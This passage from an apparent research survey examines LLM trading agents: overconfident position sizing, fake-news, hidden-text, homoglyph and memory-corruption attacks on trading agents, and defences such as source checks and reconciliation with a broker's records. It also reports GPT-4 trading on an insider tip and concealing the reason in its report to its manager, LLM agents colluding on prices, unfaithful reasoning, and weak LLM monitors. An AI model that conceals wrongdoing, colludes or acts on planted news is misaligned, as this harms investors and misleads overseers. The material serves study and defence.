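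The score measures how firm a model's view is, not whether the view is to buy, so it doesn't show that models prefer to own large companies. The result still matters for sizing bets. Evenly balanced evidence should lead to a probability near 50% and a stake near zero, but a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten looks certain. Four of the six models also significantly favoured arguments for betting against recent price trends, which could lead an agent to buy more of a falling stock. The models often kept these views when given new evidence. When the opposing arguments predicted a 15% price move and the supporting ones only 5%, most models reversed their decision less than 60% of the time.

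A model's leaning can also come from the text it reads. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, of which 72% had a bullish rating and only 0.3% a bearish one. GPT-5 reached the same rating as the analyst 87.4% of the time when the sentence containing the rating was removed, presumably because the rest of the report argued for it. Agreement rose to 94.6% when the sentence was restored. Models also shifted toward false ratings when Hu and Zhao substituted them for the real ones.

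Copying these ratings did not help the models predict returns. When the rating was visible, models and analysts were both right about 33% of the time on a three-way classification of later returns, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Removing strongly opinionated sentences improved some models' accuracy by two to four points. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) explores correcting the model more directly, by adjusting a single neuron to move a measured investment preference toward a chosen target. Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot do this.

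### When the whole portfolio is too risky

Sensibly sized positions can still add up to a large loss if they fall together. In *PortBench*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) had ten models manage simulated portfolios of shares, bonds, cryptocurrencies and other assets for conservative, balanced and aggressive investors. In the calm market of 2024, all 30 portfolios stayed within their drawdown limits. When Zhao and colleagues tested the models on the market falls of 2015–16, 2020 and 2022, every model broke the conservative investor's 10% limit at least once, and the worst of these portfolios fell by 17.7%. Nine models stayed within the balanced investor's 20% limit throughout, and all ten stayed within the aggressive investor's 35% limit.

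Most of the models in the revised study did not follow the rules, so the results no longer support an earlier version's conclusion that models which followed every rule still suffered catastrophic drawdowns. The conservative investor wanted at most 40% in shares and cryptocurrencies and at least 40% in bonds and cash, and nine of the ten models never met both limits at any decision in 2024. The design of the test may partly explain this, because the investor's profile appeared in the prompts for interpreting the market and choosing what to buy, but not in the step that set the size of each holding.

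The portfolios were also less diversified than they looked. They held 73 assets on average, but put too much weight on assets that tend to move together. Spreading the money equally among the same assets within each asset class would have lowered estimated volatility by 8.5% on average.

### Testing the remedies

Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the rate at which similar past forecasts came true. If a model's 90% forecasts have been right 60% of the time, the code puts 60% into the Kelly formula, and the stake falls from 80% to 20%. With 100 independent past forecasts, that rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable, because if the true rate were 60% and the estimate were 65%, the stake would be 30% and the account would still grow by about 1.5% per bet.

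Forecasts about stocks that rise and fall together are not independent, so a real trading record contains less information than its length suggests. The vendor may also replace the model before the record is long enough to use. *FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) adds that a correction fitted in a quiet market may fail in a crisis.

A trader can stake a fraction of the Kelly amount without such a record. In the example above, a quarter of the 80% stake happens to be the correct 20%. But if the 90% forecasts came true only half the time, the same quarter-Kelly stake would lose about 2% per bet, since no staking rule can make a profit from forecasts with no advantage. The KellyBench results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly used fractional Kelly stakes and never went bankrupt, but it still lost 11% on average.

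A fixed stake, such as 1% of the account, does not depend on the model's confidence, so overconfidence cannot enlarge it. When the forecasts are good, the account grows more slowly, at about 0.2% per bet in the example instead of 2.0%. That seems acceptable while the skill of trading agents remains so uncertain. Many small bets in the same direction can still add up to a large one, so the account also needs a limit on its total position.

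Abstention means making no forecast when the evidence is thin. FinAbstain, a system design by Torres and colleagues, computes an uncertainty score from several signals, including disagreement between its agents, contradictions between sources and different answers on repeated runs. If the score is too high, the system can decline to forecast, look for more evidence, reduce the position or refer the case to a person. Torres and colleagues clearly label all their results as simulated values made up to illustrate the design, so the results are not evidence that it works. Ren and colleagues nevertheless cite FinAbstain as having raised accuracy.

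Tests suggest that LLMs are not good at abstaining without help. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and reports that larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average according to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), but improved their accuracy on other questions. The same paper describes research in which general-purpose models committed to an answer too readily when financial questions lacked necessary information.

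A separate check may work better than relying on the model to abstain on its own. *Solving versus Verifying* describes a tax-reasoning system in which a second model call looks for contradictions in the question and can override the first answer. This brought abstention to between 70% and 83% and reduced accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 percentage points. Contradictions in a tax question are easier to define than weak evidence about a stock, so the result may not carry over to trading.

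Some models can detect from their own results that they have no advantage. KellyBench required at least one bet on every match day, so an agent could not abstain completely. After its results in one run showed no advantage over the bookmakers, GPT-5.4 cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season.

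## False news and corrupted data

A trading agent with a well-calibrated model and sensible position sizes can still lose money if it acts on false information. A corrupted input is information that reaches the agent in a false or altered form, whether through an attack or by mistake.

Suppose someone wants agents to sell shares in Velmora Motors. They could publish a false but plausible story that police have arrested its chief executive, or alter a genuine headline so that software reads it differently from a person, for instance by adding hidden words. They could also hide an instruction in a document, such as one telling any AI system that reads it to sell. This attack is called prompt injection. Or they could add a false entry to an agent's memory or its record of the shares it owns. Anyone with a public account can publish a story, but changing an agent's records usually requires access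 to the system it runs on.

### Hoaxes that moved markets before LLMs

In 2000, a fake press release cost the network-equipment maker Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes.

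Some people plant false stories for profit. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farmland, had bet against its shares before publishing it.

These hoaxes succeeded without LLMs, but LLM agents make such attacks easier. The 2013 hackers needed control of a trusted account, but an agent that reads social media may act on a post from any account. It can also trade before a person would have checked for a second report, and many agents that read the same post may trade at the same time. When Wang and Saxena gave the Emulex release to three 2026 models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash), all three sold their whole positions.

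### Plausible stories and hidden instructions

For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini and recorded about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the size of its order. Fabricated financial information succeeded 62% of the time, and two short reports of executive scandals succeeded on every stock in every run. The agent's decisions did not change in any of 150 reruns without a fake item, so chance does not explain these results.

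Planted instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. Wang and Saxena argue that this is because an instruction to abandon the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, while the task requires the agent to act on news of an arrest. Their agent had no tools, and prompt injection may be more dangerous for an agent that can also send messages or move money.

When Wang and Saxena removed wording that made a false arrest report sound authoritative but kept the claim the same, the report's success rate fell from 100% to zero. The agent did distinguish between companies, as false news about one changed only 7% of its decisions about another. But in a smaller test on three stocks, the attack still worked every time when the fake report appeared among 240 other headlines about the general market.

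A changed decision does not always lose money. A single fake item made little difference to the final value of a $10,000 account. In a two-month campaign of falsely positive news, the attacker chose the direction of the trades, but accounts ended up worth $1,309 more on average than they would otherwise have been, mainly because one of the six stocks happened to rise sharply. The campaign also increased the largest drawdown by 7.9 percentage points.

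Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, found a similar gap between decisions and profits. They fed subtly altered news to an agent trading Bitcoin on 60 days of data from 2023, and changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Fake items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%) differed from those in a clean run. (Ren and colleagues describe the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different quantity.) Without the changed instructions, the attack altered 14 decisions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since an LLM can answer the same prompt differently.

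The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other attacks changed fewer decisions but raised the return to between 40% and 53%. An owner who checks only the profit over two months could therefore easily miss an attack.

### Whether newer models resist better

In their main tests, Wang and Saxena placed each fake item under a label that marked it as adversarial. They then tried 12 of their most effective stories on four models, both with the label and as ordinary headlines in the news feed.

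| Model | Decisions changed, fake item labelled | Decisions changed, fake item unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared unaffected by fake news in the labelled test, but fake news outside a test carries no label. In a separate test with labelled items, the strongest attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. False scandal reports did not change GPT-5's decisions on two stocks it was not going to trade, but the same reports often reversed its decisions on three stocks it favoured.

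Newer models are therefore somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o-mini in some cases, but none of the tested models is safe. Most of them are fast, cheap models, which Wang and Saxena consider the realistic choice for trading on news. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but greater ability mainly helps a model notice contradictions in what it reads. Nothing else in the feed contradicts a fresh report of an arrest, so the model needs information from outside the feed to find out that the report is false.

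### Text that software reads differently

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much a trading system could lose from altered headlines about one stock on one day. The simulated system traded ten large American stocks for 14 months with $1 million. It combined price forecasts with scores from FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, and earned 19.22% when nobody interfered.

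In one attack, the researchers replaced letters in company names with look-alikes from another alphabet. The system failed to match 99% of the altered headlines to the right company, and its final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average. In the other attack, they added hidden text that reversed the apparent sentiment of about two-thirds of the headlines. This lowered the final return by 3.18 points on average. The largest drop under both attacks was 17.70 points, from altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. All these figures refer to total return over 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls them annual.

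One day's headlines can matter this much because a changed trade affects the cash available for later trades. This also makes the effect hard to predict. Altering the headlines on one of the days raised the return by 4.58 points. The 17.70-point loss is the worst of several thousand simulations, and an attacker could not have known in advance which day would produce it. The average loss is more informative, and it would have left the system with a profit of about 15.5%, giving its owner little reason to suspect anything.

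Rizvani and colleagues report that the attacks also worked on systems built with other models, including OpenAI's o3. However, they assumed nothing cleaned the headlines first. In a few milliseconds, ordinary code can delete invisible text and flag names that mix alphabets, which makes this the easiest kind of corruption to remove.

### False memories and false holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted the trading agents' own records. They ran two kinds of agent on about 100 American stocks for October 2025. One kind chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed a fixed sequence of steps. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs.

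In the most damaging test, the fixed-sequence agent saw false holdings while the record of its trades stayed correct. It kept reading that it owned shares, so it kept selling them. The simulation allowed short selling, and the agent built up a large bet against a rising market. It lost 61% of its money, compared with a gain of 0.91% in the clean run. The agent that chose its own actions saw the opposite error and kept buying a stock that it appeared not to own. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%, but only because the stock went up.

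Yan and colleagues conclude that such errors can grow into large losses without triggering conventional safeguards. The 61% figure probably overstates the danger at a real broker, because the fixed-sequence agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account. Most brokers would have stopped a customer with a $5,000 account long before positions grew that large.

In another test, the researchers added invented trades to the agents' history files. The agents read these entries as genuine in every later session, so one false entry could affect many decisions. The return of the agent that chose its own actions fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the other agent's fell from 0.99% to −0.17%.

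A false record can also arise without tampering. When Yan and colleagues fed an agent false prices, it bought nine Apple shares one day and sold them the next. On the third day, it wrongly treated the shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

### How one headline leads to two orders

A trading agent can store false news in its memory and act on it days later. In the fictional NVIDIA case from Ren and colleagues, the agent reads an altered headline on day 1 and stores a false belief based on it. That belief leads it to buy 3,000 shares in two orders, on days 3 and 5. The agent reports 90% confidence before the first order, and nobody investigates until a loss appears on day 9.

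If the news service had withdrawn the headline on day 2, the agent would probably still have bought the shares, because both orders depended on the belief stored in its memory. A correction has to update that memory as well as the news feed, which is possible only if the system recorded which headline each belief came from.

### Checking where a story came from

The quickest defence is to accept news only from approved sources. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this with small open models that retrieved news articles and then forecast the answers to 500 questions. When the system accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers, fake articles from unknown publishers had no measurable effect, and forecasts based on genuine news were no less accurate. But when the same fake articles carried the names of approved publishers, then of the forecasts that could change, 77%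 moved to the wrong side of 50%.

The check therefore has to rely on something harder to fake than a name, such as a digital signature or a direct connection to the publisher. Checking a signature takes milliseconds, but it would not have helped in 2013, because the false message came from the Associated Press's own account.

A stricter rule is to act only on a company's official filings. This would filter out most invented stories, but American companies generally have four business days to report a major event in a filing. An agent that waits that long cannot profit from the market's first reaction to the news.

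Filtering on the text alone is less promising, because a false report of an arrest can read exactly like a true one. Lu and Zhang tried a filter that detects the unusually predictable wording of machine-written articles. It removed all of their original fakes, but only 31% after Lu and Zhang changed how they generated the articles.

### Waiting for a second source

Waiting for confirmation would probably have protected an agent in 2013, since no other reporter could have confirmed explosions that had not happened. But many outlets repeat a single source. Suppose each of two outlets has a 10% chance of publishing a certain false story. If they check it independently, both will publish it 1% of the time. If one copies the other, both will publish it 10% of the time, and the agent gains nothing by waiting.

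Lu and Zhang found that, of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line, adding one fake article per question moved 56% across it, and adding ten moved 89%. False content did not cause all of this effect, because five neutral articles moved 30% of forecasts in the same direction. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median reduced the effect of one fake to roughly the level of chance. With five fakes, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time because the fakes could outnumber the genuine articles.

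Having several models examine the same story has a similar weakness. Wang and Saxena compared two designs with three analyst models each. When the analysts worked separately and another model combined their views for the trader, the attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated first, it was 74%, apparently because the debate turned one false story into a consensus. The design with separate analysts may also reject true stories, since it could not distinguish a genuine report of an arrest from a false one.

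The extra model calls for these checks add seconds or minutes to each decision, and waiting for a second report may take longer. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from fresh news disappears within seconds to minutes, so a fast news trader may lose most of the profit by waiting, while an investor who plans to hold a stock for years loses very little. A possible compromise, which Wang and Saxena propose but did not test, is to limit how much an agent can trade on one unconfirmed story.

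An agent can also compare a story with market data. When Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and what had followed similar periods, the share of changed decisions fell from 26.67% to 18.33%. But price history cannot confirm an event that has just happened. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena examined 15 published academic designs for trading agents and found none that both checked where a story came from and compared it with other sources.

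### Reconciling the agent's record with the broker's

Trading firms compare their own books with their broker's records every day. Code can do the same before each of an agent's orders by requesting the account's holdings from the broker and replacing the agent's figure if it differs. The request usually takes a fraction of a second, a delay that matters only to very fast traders. A daily comparison adds even less delay, but the agent could trade on a false figure for hours.

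Reconciling the agent's records with the broker's should have prevented the 61% loss in *TradeTrap*, where the true record was intact but the agent did not see it. The evidence is indirect, because Ren and colleagues found no study that deliberately corrupted an agent's records and then reconciled them with a broker's.

Reconciliation corrects the agent's record of its holdings, but not its information about the market. In the NVIDIA case, the agent's record shows 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Comparing them would reveal the missing 200 shares but not the false headline, because the agent did buy the other 2,800.

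## Misconduct nobody ordered, and finding out why an agent traded

A trading agent can do harm even when everything it reads is true. Suppose an email in its feed correctly reveals that a larger carmaker will announce a takeover of Velmora Motors tomorrow, at 40% above the current share price. The agent's forecast that the shares will rise is very good, but buying them would probably be illegal.

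### Three offences and the part intent plays in them

Insider trading is buying or selling a security on the basis of important nonpublic information. In the United States, the trader or the source of the tip must also have breached a duty, such as an employee's duty to keep an employer's plans confidential. Collusion is cooperation among competitors to keep profits higher than competition would allow. Market manipulation is trading or spreading information in a way that gives others a false impression of a security's price or the demand for it. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders to make demand look strong, sells to the buyers who respond, and cancels the large orders before they fill.

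American law ties these offences to a state of mind or an agreement. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against insider trading, prohibits fraud, so the government must show that the trader meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors, but it does not stop two firms from independently charging high prices because each expects the other to do the same. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers orders that the trader intends to cancel. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation and the United Kingdom's version of it give more weight to effects. Under both, an order likely to mislead other traders about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation even if nobody intended to mislead them.

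Rules about intent are hard to apply to an LLM agent. Its owner may have written only "maximise returns within these limits" and may never have seen the email. The agent found the email and chose the trade, but a court cannot convict an agent.

Recklessness narrows this gap, because a firm that watches its agent trade on inside tips during testing and deploys it anyway will struggle to plead ignorance. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, takes a simpler view of British practice. Regulators already hold the human managers of a trading operation to the conduct rules, so those managers must make sure their algorithms comply.

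### An insider tip under pressure

In the best-known test of an agent's conduct, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent for an invented firm in a simulation. The agent received messages saying that the firm needed better results, and then a tip from a colleague about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. After trading, it had to explain its decision to its manager.

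According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 acted on the tip more often than not, and it usually concealed the reason for the trade in its report. Stronger instructions made illegal trades much less frequent, and the strongest instruction against them brought the rate close to zero but didn't eliminate them.

The experiment showed that a model can commit and conceal insider trading without anyone asking it to. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers designed one scenario to put the model under pressure and GPT-4 is now an old model. The few runs in which the model traded illegally despite the strongest instruction against it may matter more today than they did in 2023, since a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 illegal trades if 100,000 agents received such a tip.

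*ReguSim*, a 2026 test by Luo, Jiang and colleagues, examines more generally whether agents follow trading rules. It separately records what an agent says, what order it attempts, whether controls block the order, and what a surveillance monitor can see. Ren and colleagues report that agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant still attempted orders that broke them. This fits the 2023 result, but a general test of compliance cannot show whether a newer model would act on the same merger tip.

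The same test casts doubt on using a second LLM to catch violations. The LLM monitors relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing those names lowered their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught, by 8 to 18 points. The scores without names are more realistic, because a real wrongdoer's account name wouldn't reveal its role. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better than the LLMs.

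### How trading programs learn to collude

Unlike insider trading, collusion requires more than one agent, but agents may collude without exchanging messages. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in a simulated market with programs trained by reinforcement learning. The programs had better information than the rest of the market about what an asset was worth.

An invented example shows what such programs could gain. Two traders know that Velmora, now at $50, will be worth $53 tomorrow. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and for simplicity they pay the final price for all their shares. They therefore earn less on each share as they buy more.

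| What the two traders do | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 10,000 | $52.00 | $10,000 |
| Hold back together | 7,500 | $51.50 | $11,250 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 7,500 and 11,250 | $51.88 | $8,438 and $12,656 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but either can earn an extra $1,406 by buying more while the other holds back. If the opportunity arises only once, they will probably compete. If it recurs every day, the trader who held back can respond to a surprisingly high price by competing for the next few days. Each day of competition costs the other trader $1,250 compared with both holding back, so two such days cancel the gain.

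Hall reports that the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations learned strategies of this kind, called price-trigger strategies, when the market had little noise. Noise means price movement caused by traders who buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a pension fund that needs cash. In some settings the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would have, though nobody had programmed them to collude. Each program was only maximising its own profit in a game it played many times with the same opponents.

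In noisy markets the programs could not easily detect when a rival had started trading more aggressively, but they still earned more than they would have under competition, because they learned to trade too cautiously. If a large order loses money through bad luck, a program can rate large orders as poor and stop trying them, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all make this mistake and limit their orders as if they had agreed to.

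Both outcomes cost other investors money. The simulated collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the Velmora example, the price moves only $1.50 towards the true value when the traders hold back, compared with $2.00 when they compete, so anyone who sells that day gets 50 cents less per share. Yet it is hard to find the kind of agreement the Sherman Act prohibits, especially in the noisy case, where the programs do not react to one another.

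### Collusion between language models

LLMs can reach a similar result without thousands of rounds of trial and error. In experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, which Ren and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing sellers quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down, so a seller could cause collusion with a phrase that looked harmless. In another experiment, firms run by LLMs chose how much of each product to sell, and they divided the markets between them.

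In most of these experiments, sellers of goods set prices and can see what their rivals charge. A continuous double auction is closer to a stock exchange, because buyers and sellers both submit orders. When Agrawal, Teo and colleagues ran such an auction with LLM agents, the sellers colluded much more if they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Competing agents on a real exchange normally have no private channel for messages, so collusion without communication is more relevant to trading.

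A 2026 study by Yingtao Tian relied less on chance wording by using an automatic search for better prompts. The search found instructions that led agents to keep prices stable near the level a monopolist would charge, and the same strategy worked in markets the search had not covered. A firm that lets software tune its agent's prompt for profit could therefore end up with a colluding agent even though no employee wrote the instructions.

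Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Lee and Park compared how much each model colluded with how accurately its written reasoning reflected its decisions. The most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning otherwise reflected its decisions poorly. The model with the most accurate reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor that searches for suspicious statements would have caught the first model but could easily have missed the second.

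### Manipulating investors who follow trends

Dou and Goldstein have since turned from studying collusion to studying manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes their newer research. It reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

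Economists have long understood the basic scheme. Suppose several speculators buy Velmora at about $50 and push the price to $51. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, which pushes the price to $53, and the speculators sell to them. When the price falls back to $50, the trend-followers lose money. One speculator may be too small to start the rise alone, so coordination helps. Planning also helps, because the early purchases make sense only to a trader that anticipates how others will respond.

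A program can also mislead other traders through what they read. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation by David Byrd in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. Another trader bought and sold according to the feed's sentiment. The first trader learned to influence the other's orders through its posts and raised its profit by about 50%.

The victim in Byrd's simulation was an easy target because it reacted to a feed that its rival could write to. But many LLM agents also read social media, and the previous section's experiments on false news show how readily some of them act on a single post. A person planned the deception in those experiments, whereas the rival in Byrd's simulation arrived at it through a search for profit, so the rival's owner might truthfully deny having planned it.

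### Jonathan Hall's warnings

In 2024, Hall discussed collusion and manipulation using an imaginary neural-network trader named Flo, which profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo could learn to cooperate with similar programs. It could also learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, which would give it a reason to worsen shocks. This tendency might appear only in a crisis, so a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. Hall also feared that similarly built programs would make similar trades even without coordinating.

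The speech described these dangers as future possibilities and stressed that none was visible in the market at the time. Hall suggested training such programs on the regulatory rule book and repeating the training so that they do not forget it. Firms would then have to test whether a program follows the rules for their own sake or merely avoids getting caught. They should also run stress tests designed to bring out bad behaviour and reveal hidden incentives. A less risky choice, which Hall believed firms already made, is to use deep learning to find trading signals and then build those signals into simpler, more predictable algorithms.

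In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank would keep watching for dangers it had not yet thought of.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England published as "Principals and Agents". According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. These are largely the dangers Hall described in 2024, but they are less hypothetical now that brokers let customers' agents trade. They are still only warnings, and Hall's speeches give no example of agents colluding in a real market.

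### Would collusion survive outside a simulation?

One objection is that real markets have far more participants than these simulations, and anyone can join. In the Velmora example, if two traders hold back and a third arrives who does not, the newcomer's best choice is to buy 7,500 shares. The price then rises to $52.25, and everyone's profit per share falls from $1.50 to 75 cents. The original two lose half their profit and have little reason to keep holding back.

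Larger groups also have more trouble getting every member to hold back. With ten traders in the example, each would earn $2,250 by holding back, while one that stopped would earn about $6,800. The others would have to compete for four days to cancel that gain, compared with two days when there are only two traders. The trader that stopped holding back would push the price up by about 68 cents, which the others would have trouble detecting if pension funds and other outsiders often move it by a dollar.

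The objection is strong against price-trigger strategies, which depend on noticing and punishing a rival. It is weaker against the excessive caution that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in noisy markets, because that caution needs no punishment. A newcomer with a different method would still profit from the others' excessive caution, but one with the same learning method might repeat it. Firms' programs can therefore compete less than one would expect from the number of firms in the market.

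Some markets also have few informed traders. Only a handful of firms may closely follow a small company's shares or a rarely traded bond, so the objection is weaker there than for Apple or Microsoft. Collusion by LLM traders is well established in laboratory experiments, but Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

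Whether an agent traded on an inside tip, colluded or made an honest mistake depends on why it placed the order. Reviewers can ask the agent or read the reasoning it wrote at the time, but these explanations may be unreliable. In 2023, a reviewer who relied on GPT-4's reports to its manager would have accepted a false account.

A model's explanation of its decision can be wrong even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), whose work Ren and colleagues summarise, asked models which inputs had mattered most in financial classification tasks. The models' answers did not match the results from SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to an answer by comparing the answers with and without it. An agent might similarly say it bought Velmora because of the electric bus order when the recent rise in the share price had more influence.

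The same problem appeared in Alpha Arena, the real-money cryptocurrency contest, where one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. The problem therefore also occurs outside simulations, though a single test cannot show how common it is.

Training can widen the gap between an LLM's written reasoning and how it made its decision. When developers reward the model for profitable trades or well-structured answers, the reward shapes the reasoning as well as the decision, so the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well whether or not it describes how the decision was made.

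Researchers can sometimes instead measure activity inside the model that is linked to concepts such as risk aversion. This requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Even with that access, a simplified account of a complex model leaves something out. Hall argues that a manager who chooses a complex trading model over a simple one is responsible for whatever difference that makes, and cannot excuse a bad trade by saying that the model departed from its simplified explanation.

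### Replaying the decision

A better test is to rerun the decision without the bus headline. If the agent still buys Velmora, the headline was probably not the cause. This test works well for an older rule-based program but less well for an LLM agent, whose answer can vary from run to run.

In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Raffi Khatchadourian reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Ren and colleagues report that frontier models repeated themselves between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. No model was both repeatable and accurate, so a firm cannot solve the problem by choosing the most consistent model, because that model may give the same wrong answer every time.

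A single replay therefore proves little. Suppose the agent buys Velmora in 80% of runs with the headline. If the reviewer removes the headline and the agent doesn't buy, that is weak evidence that the headline mattered, because the agent skips the purchase in one run in five even with the headline. Suppose instead that the reviewer runs each version 20 times, and the agent buys 16 times with the headline and 6 times without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, so the headline almost certainly mattered.

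Running the agent repeatedly can show what usually influences it, but not what happened when it placed the order in question. The reviewer also needs the same model. If the vendor has updated it since, a different answer may come from the update, from chance or from an input that the reviewer failed to restore. The reviewer can tell these explanations apart only with a record made at the time of the trade.

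### A record that someone else can check

Ren and colleagues propose testing such records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them without relying on the agent's own explanation. They name five elements this requires. The table applies them to the fictional NVIDIA case, in which an altered headline on day 1 led an agent to order 1,000 shares on day 5.

| Element | Entry for the day 5 order | What a reviewer can check |
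|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its news feed and its arrival on day 1, with prices up to day 5 | Whether the source really published the headline |
| Model version and configuration | The model, prompt and sampling settings in use on day 5 | Whether an update could explain a different result on replay |
| Reasoning | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | Whether other evidence supports the stated reason |
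| Link from order to intent | A plan to buy 1,000 shares, which passed a check against a 3,000-share limit | Whether the order matched the plan and the agent's authority |
| Human approval | The approval of the head of the trading desk | Who released the order |

Only the record of the reasoning relies on the agent's own account. Ordinary software can record the rest, as long as the agent can't change the files. The broker's confirmation adds evidence from outside the firm. Here it shows that only 800 of the 1,000 shares were bought, which explains why the agent's record showed 200 more shares than the broker's.

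The record also needs to include the agent's memory, because a list of the news that arrived on day 5 would not show the stored belief behind that day's order. If the record links each stored belief to its source and each order to the beliefs behind it, a reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline. The reviewer can also trace the headline forward to both share purchases, and see that a bond trade on day 4 was unrelated to the headline.

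No study in the survey recorded all five elements, and the closest recorded three. Alpha Arena and NextFund, which tracks the performance of agents that manage portfolios, recorded inputs, reasoning and the link from order to intent, but not human approval or the model's version. Another design, *Authority-Inference Separation* (2026), recorded approvals, the link from order to intent and the version of the firm's policy, but not the agent's reasoning. Researchers recorded what agents said far more often than who approved an order or whether the decision could be repeated.

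This finding is provisional. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, and a study counted as recording an element only if it used that element as evidence. Some researchers may have kept fuller logs than their papers show. The survey covers only research papers, so it does not show what banks and trading firms store privately. The finding does mean that nobody has yet published a test of whether a complete record lets a reviewer find the cause of a bad trade.

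Systems made of several agents will be harder to review. An analyst agent may read the false headline and pass its view to a trader agent that never saw the headline. Who&When is a set of failed runs by teams of LLM agents on tasks outside finance. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, so a firm might know which agent failed without knowing what to fix.

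Firms also need a reason to open a review, and a loss is an unreliable one. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), Na, Wang and colleagues attacked the members of simulated trading teams, and the median financial loss from a successful attack was zero. Reviewers who look only at losing trades would miss many compromised decisions. Checking a random sample of orders would catch some of them and would also find illegal trades that made money, as insider trades usually do.

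When agents trade all day, people cannot read the full record of every decision. Ren and colleagues suggest giving part of the work to another LLM, which would have read-only access to the records and cite the entries behind each finding. It should come from a different model family, so that it is less likely to share the trading agent's blind spots, and a person would sign off on its conclusions. They have not tested the design. The LLM monitors in *ReguSim* performed poorly, which is a reason for that person to check the cited entries instead of the summary.

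### What Rule 17a-4 covers

American brokers already have to keep many records, including details of customers' orders and communications about the broker's business. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how long they must keep them, typically three or six years, and in what form. Since amendments took effect in January 2023, a broker that keeps these records electronically has been able to choose between write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite, and a system with an audit trail that can recreate any record after someone changes or deletes it.

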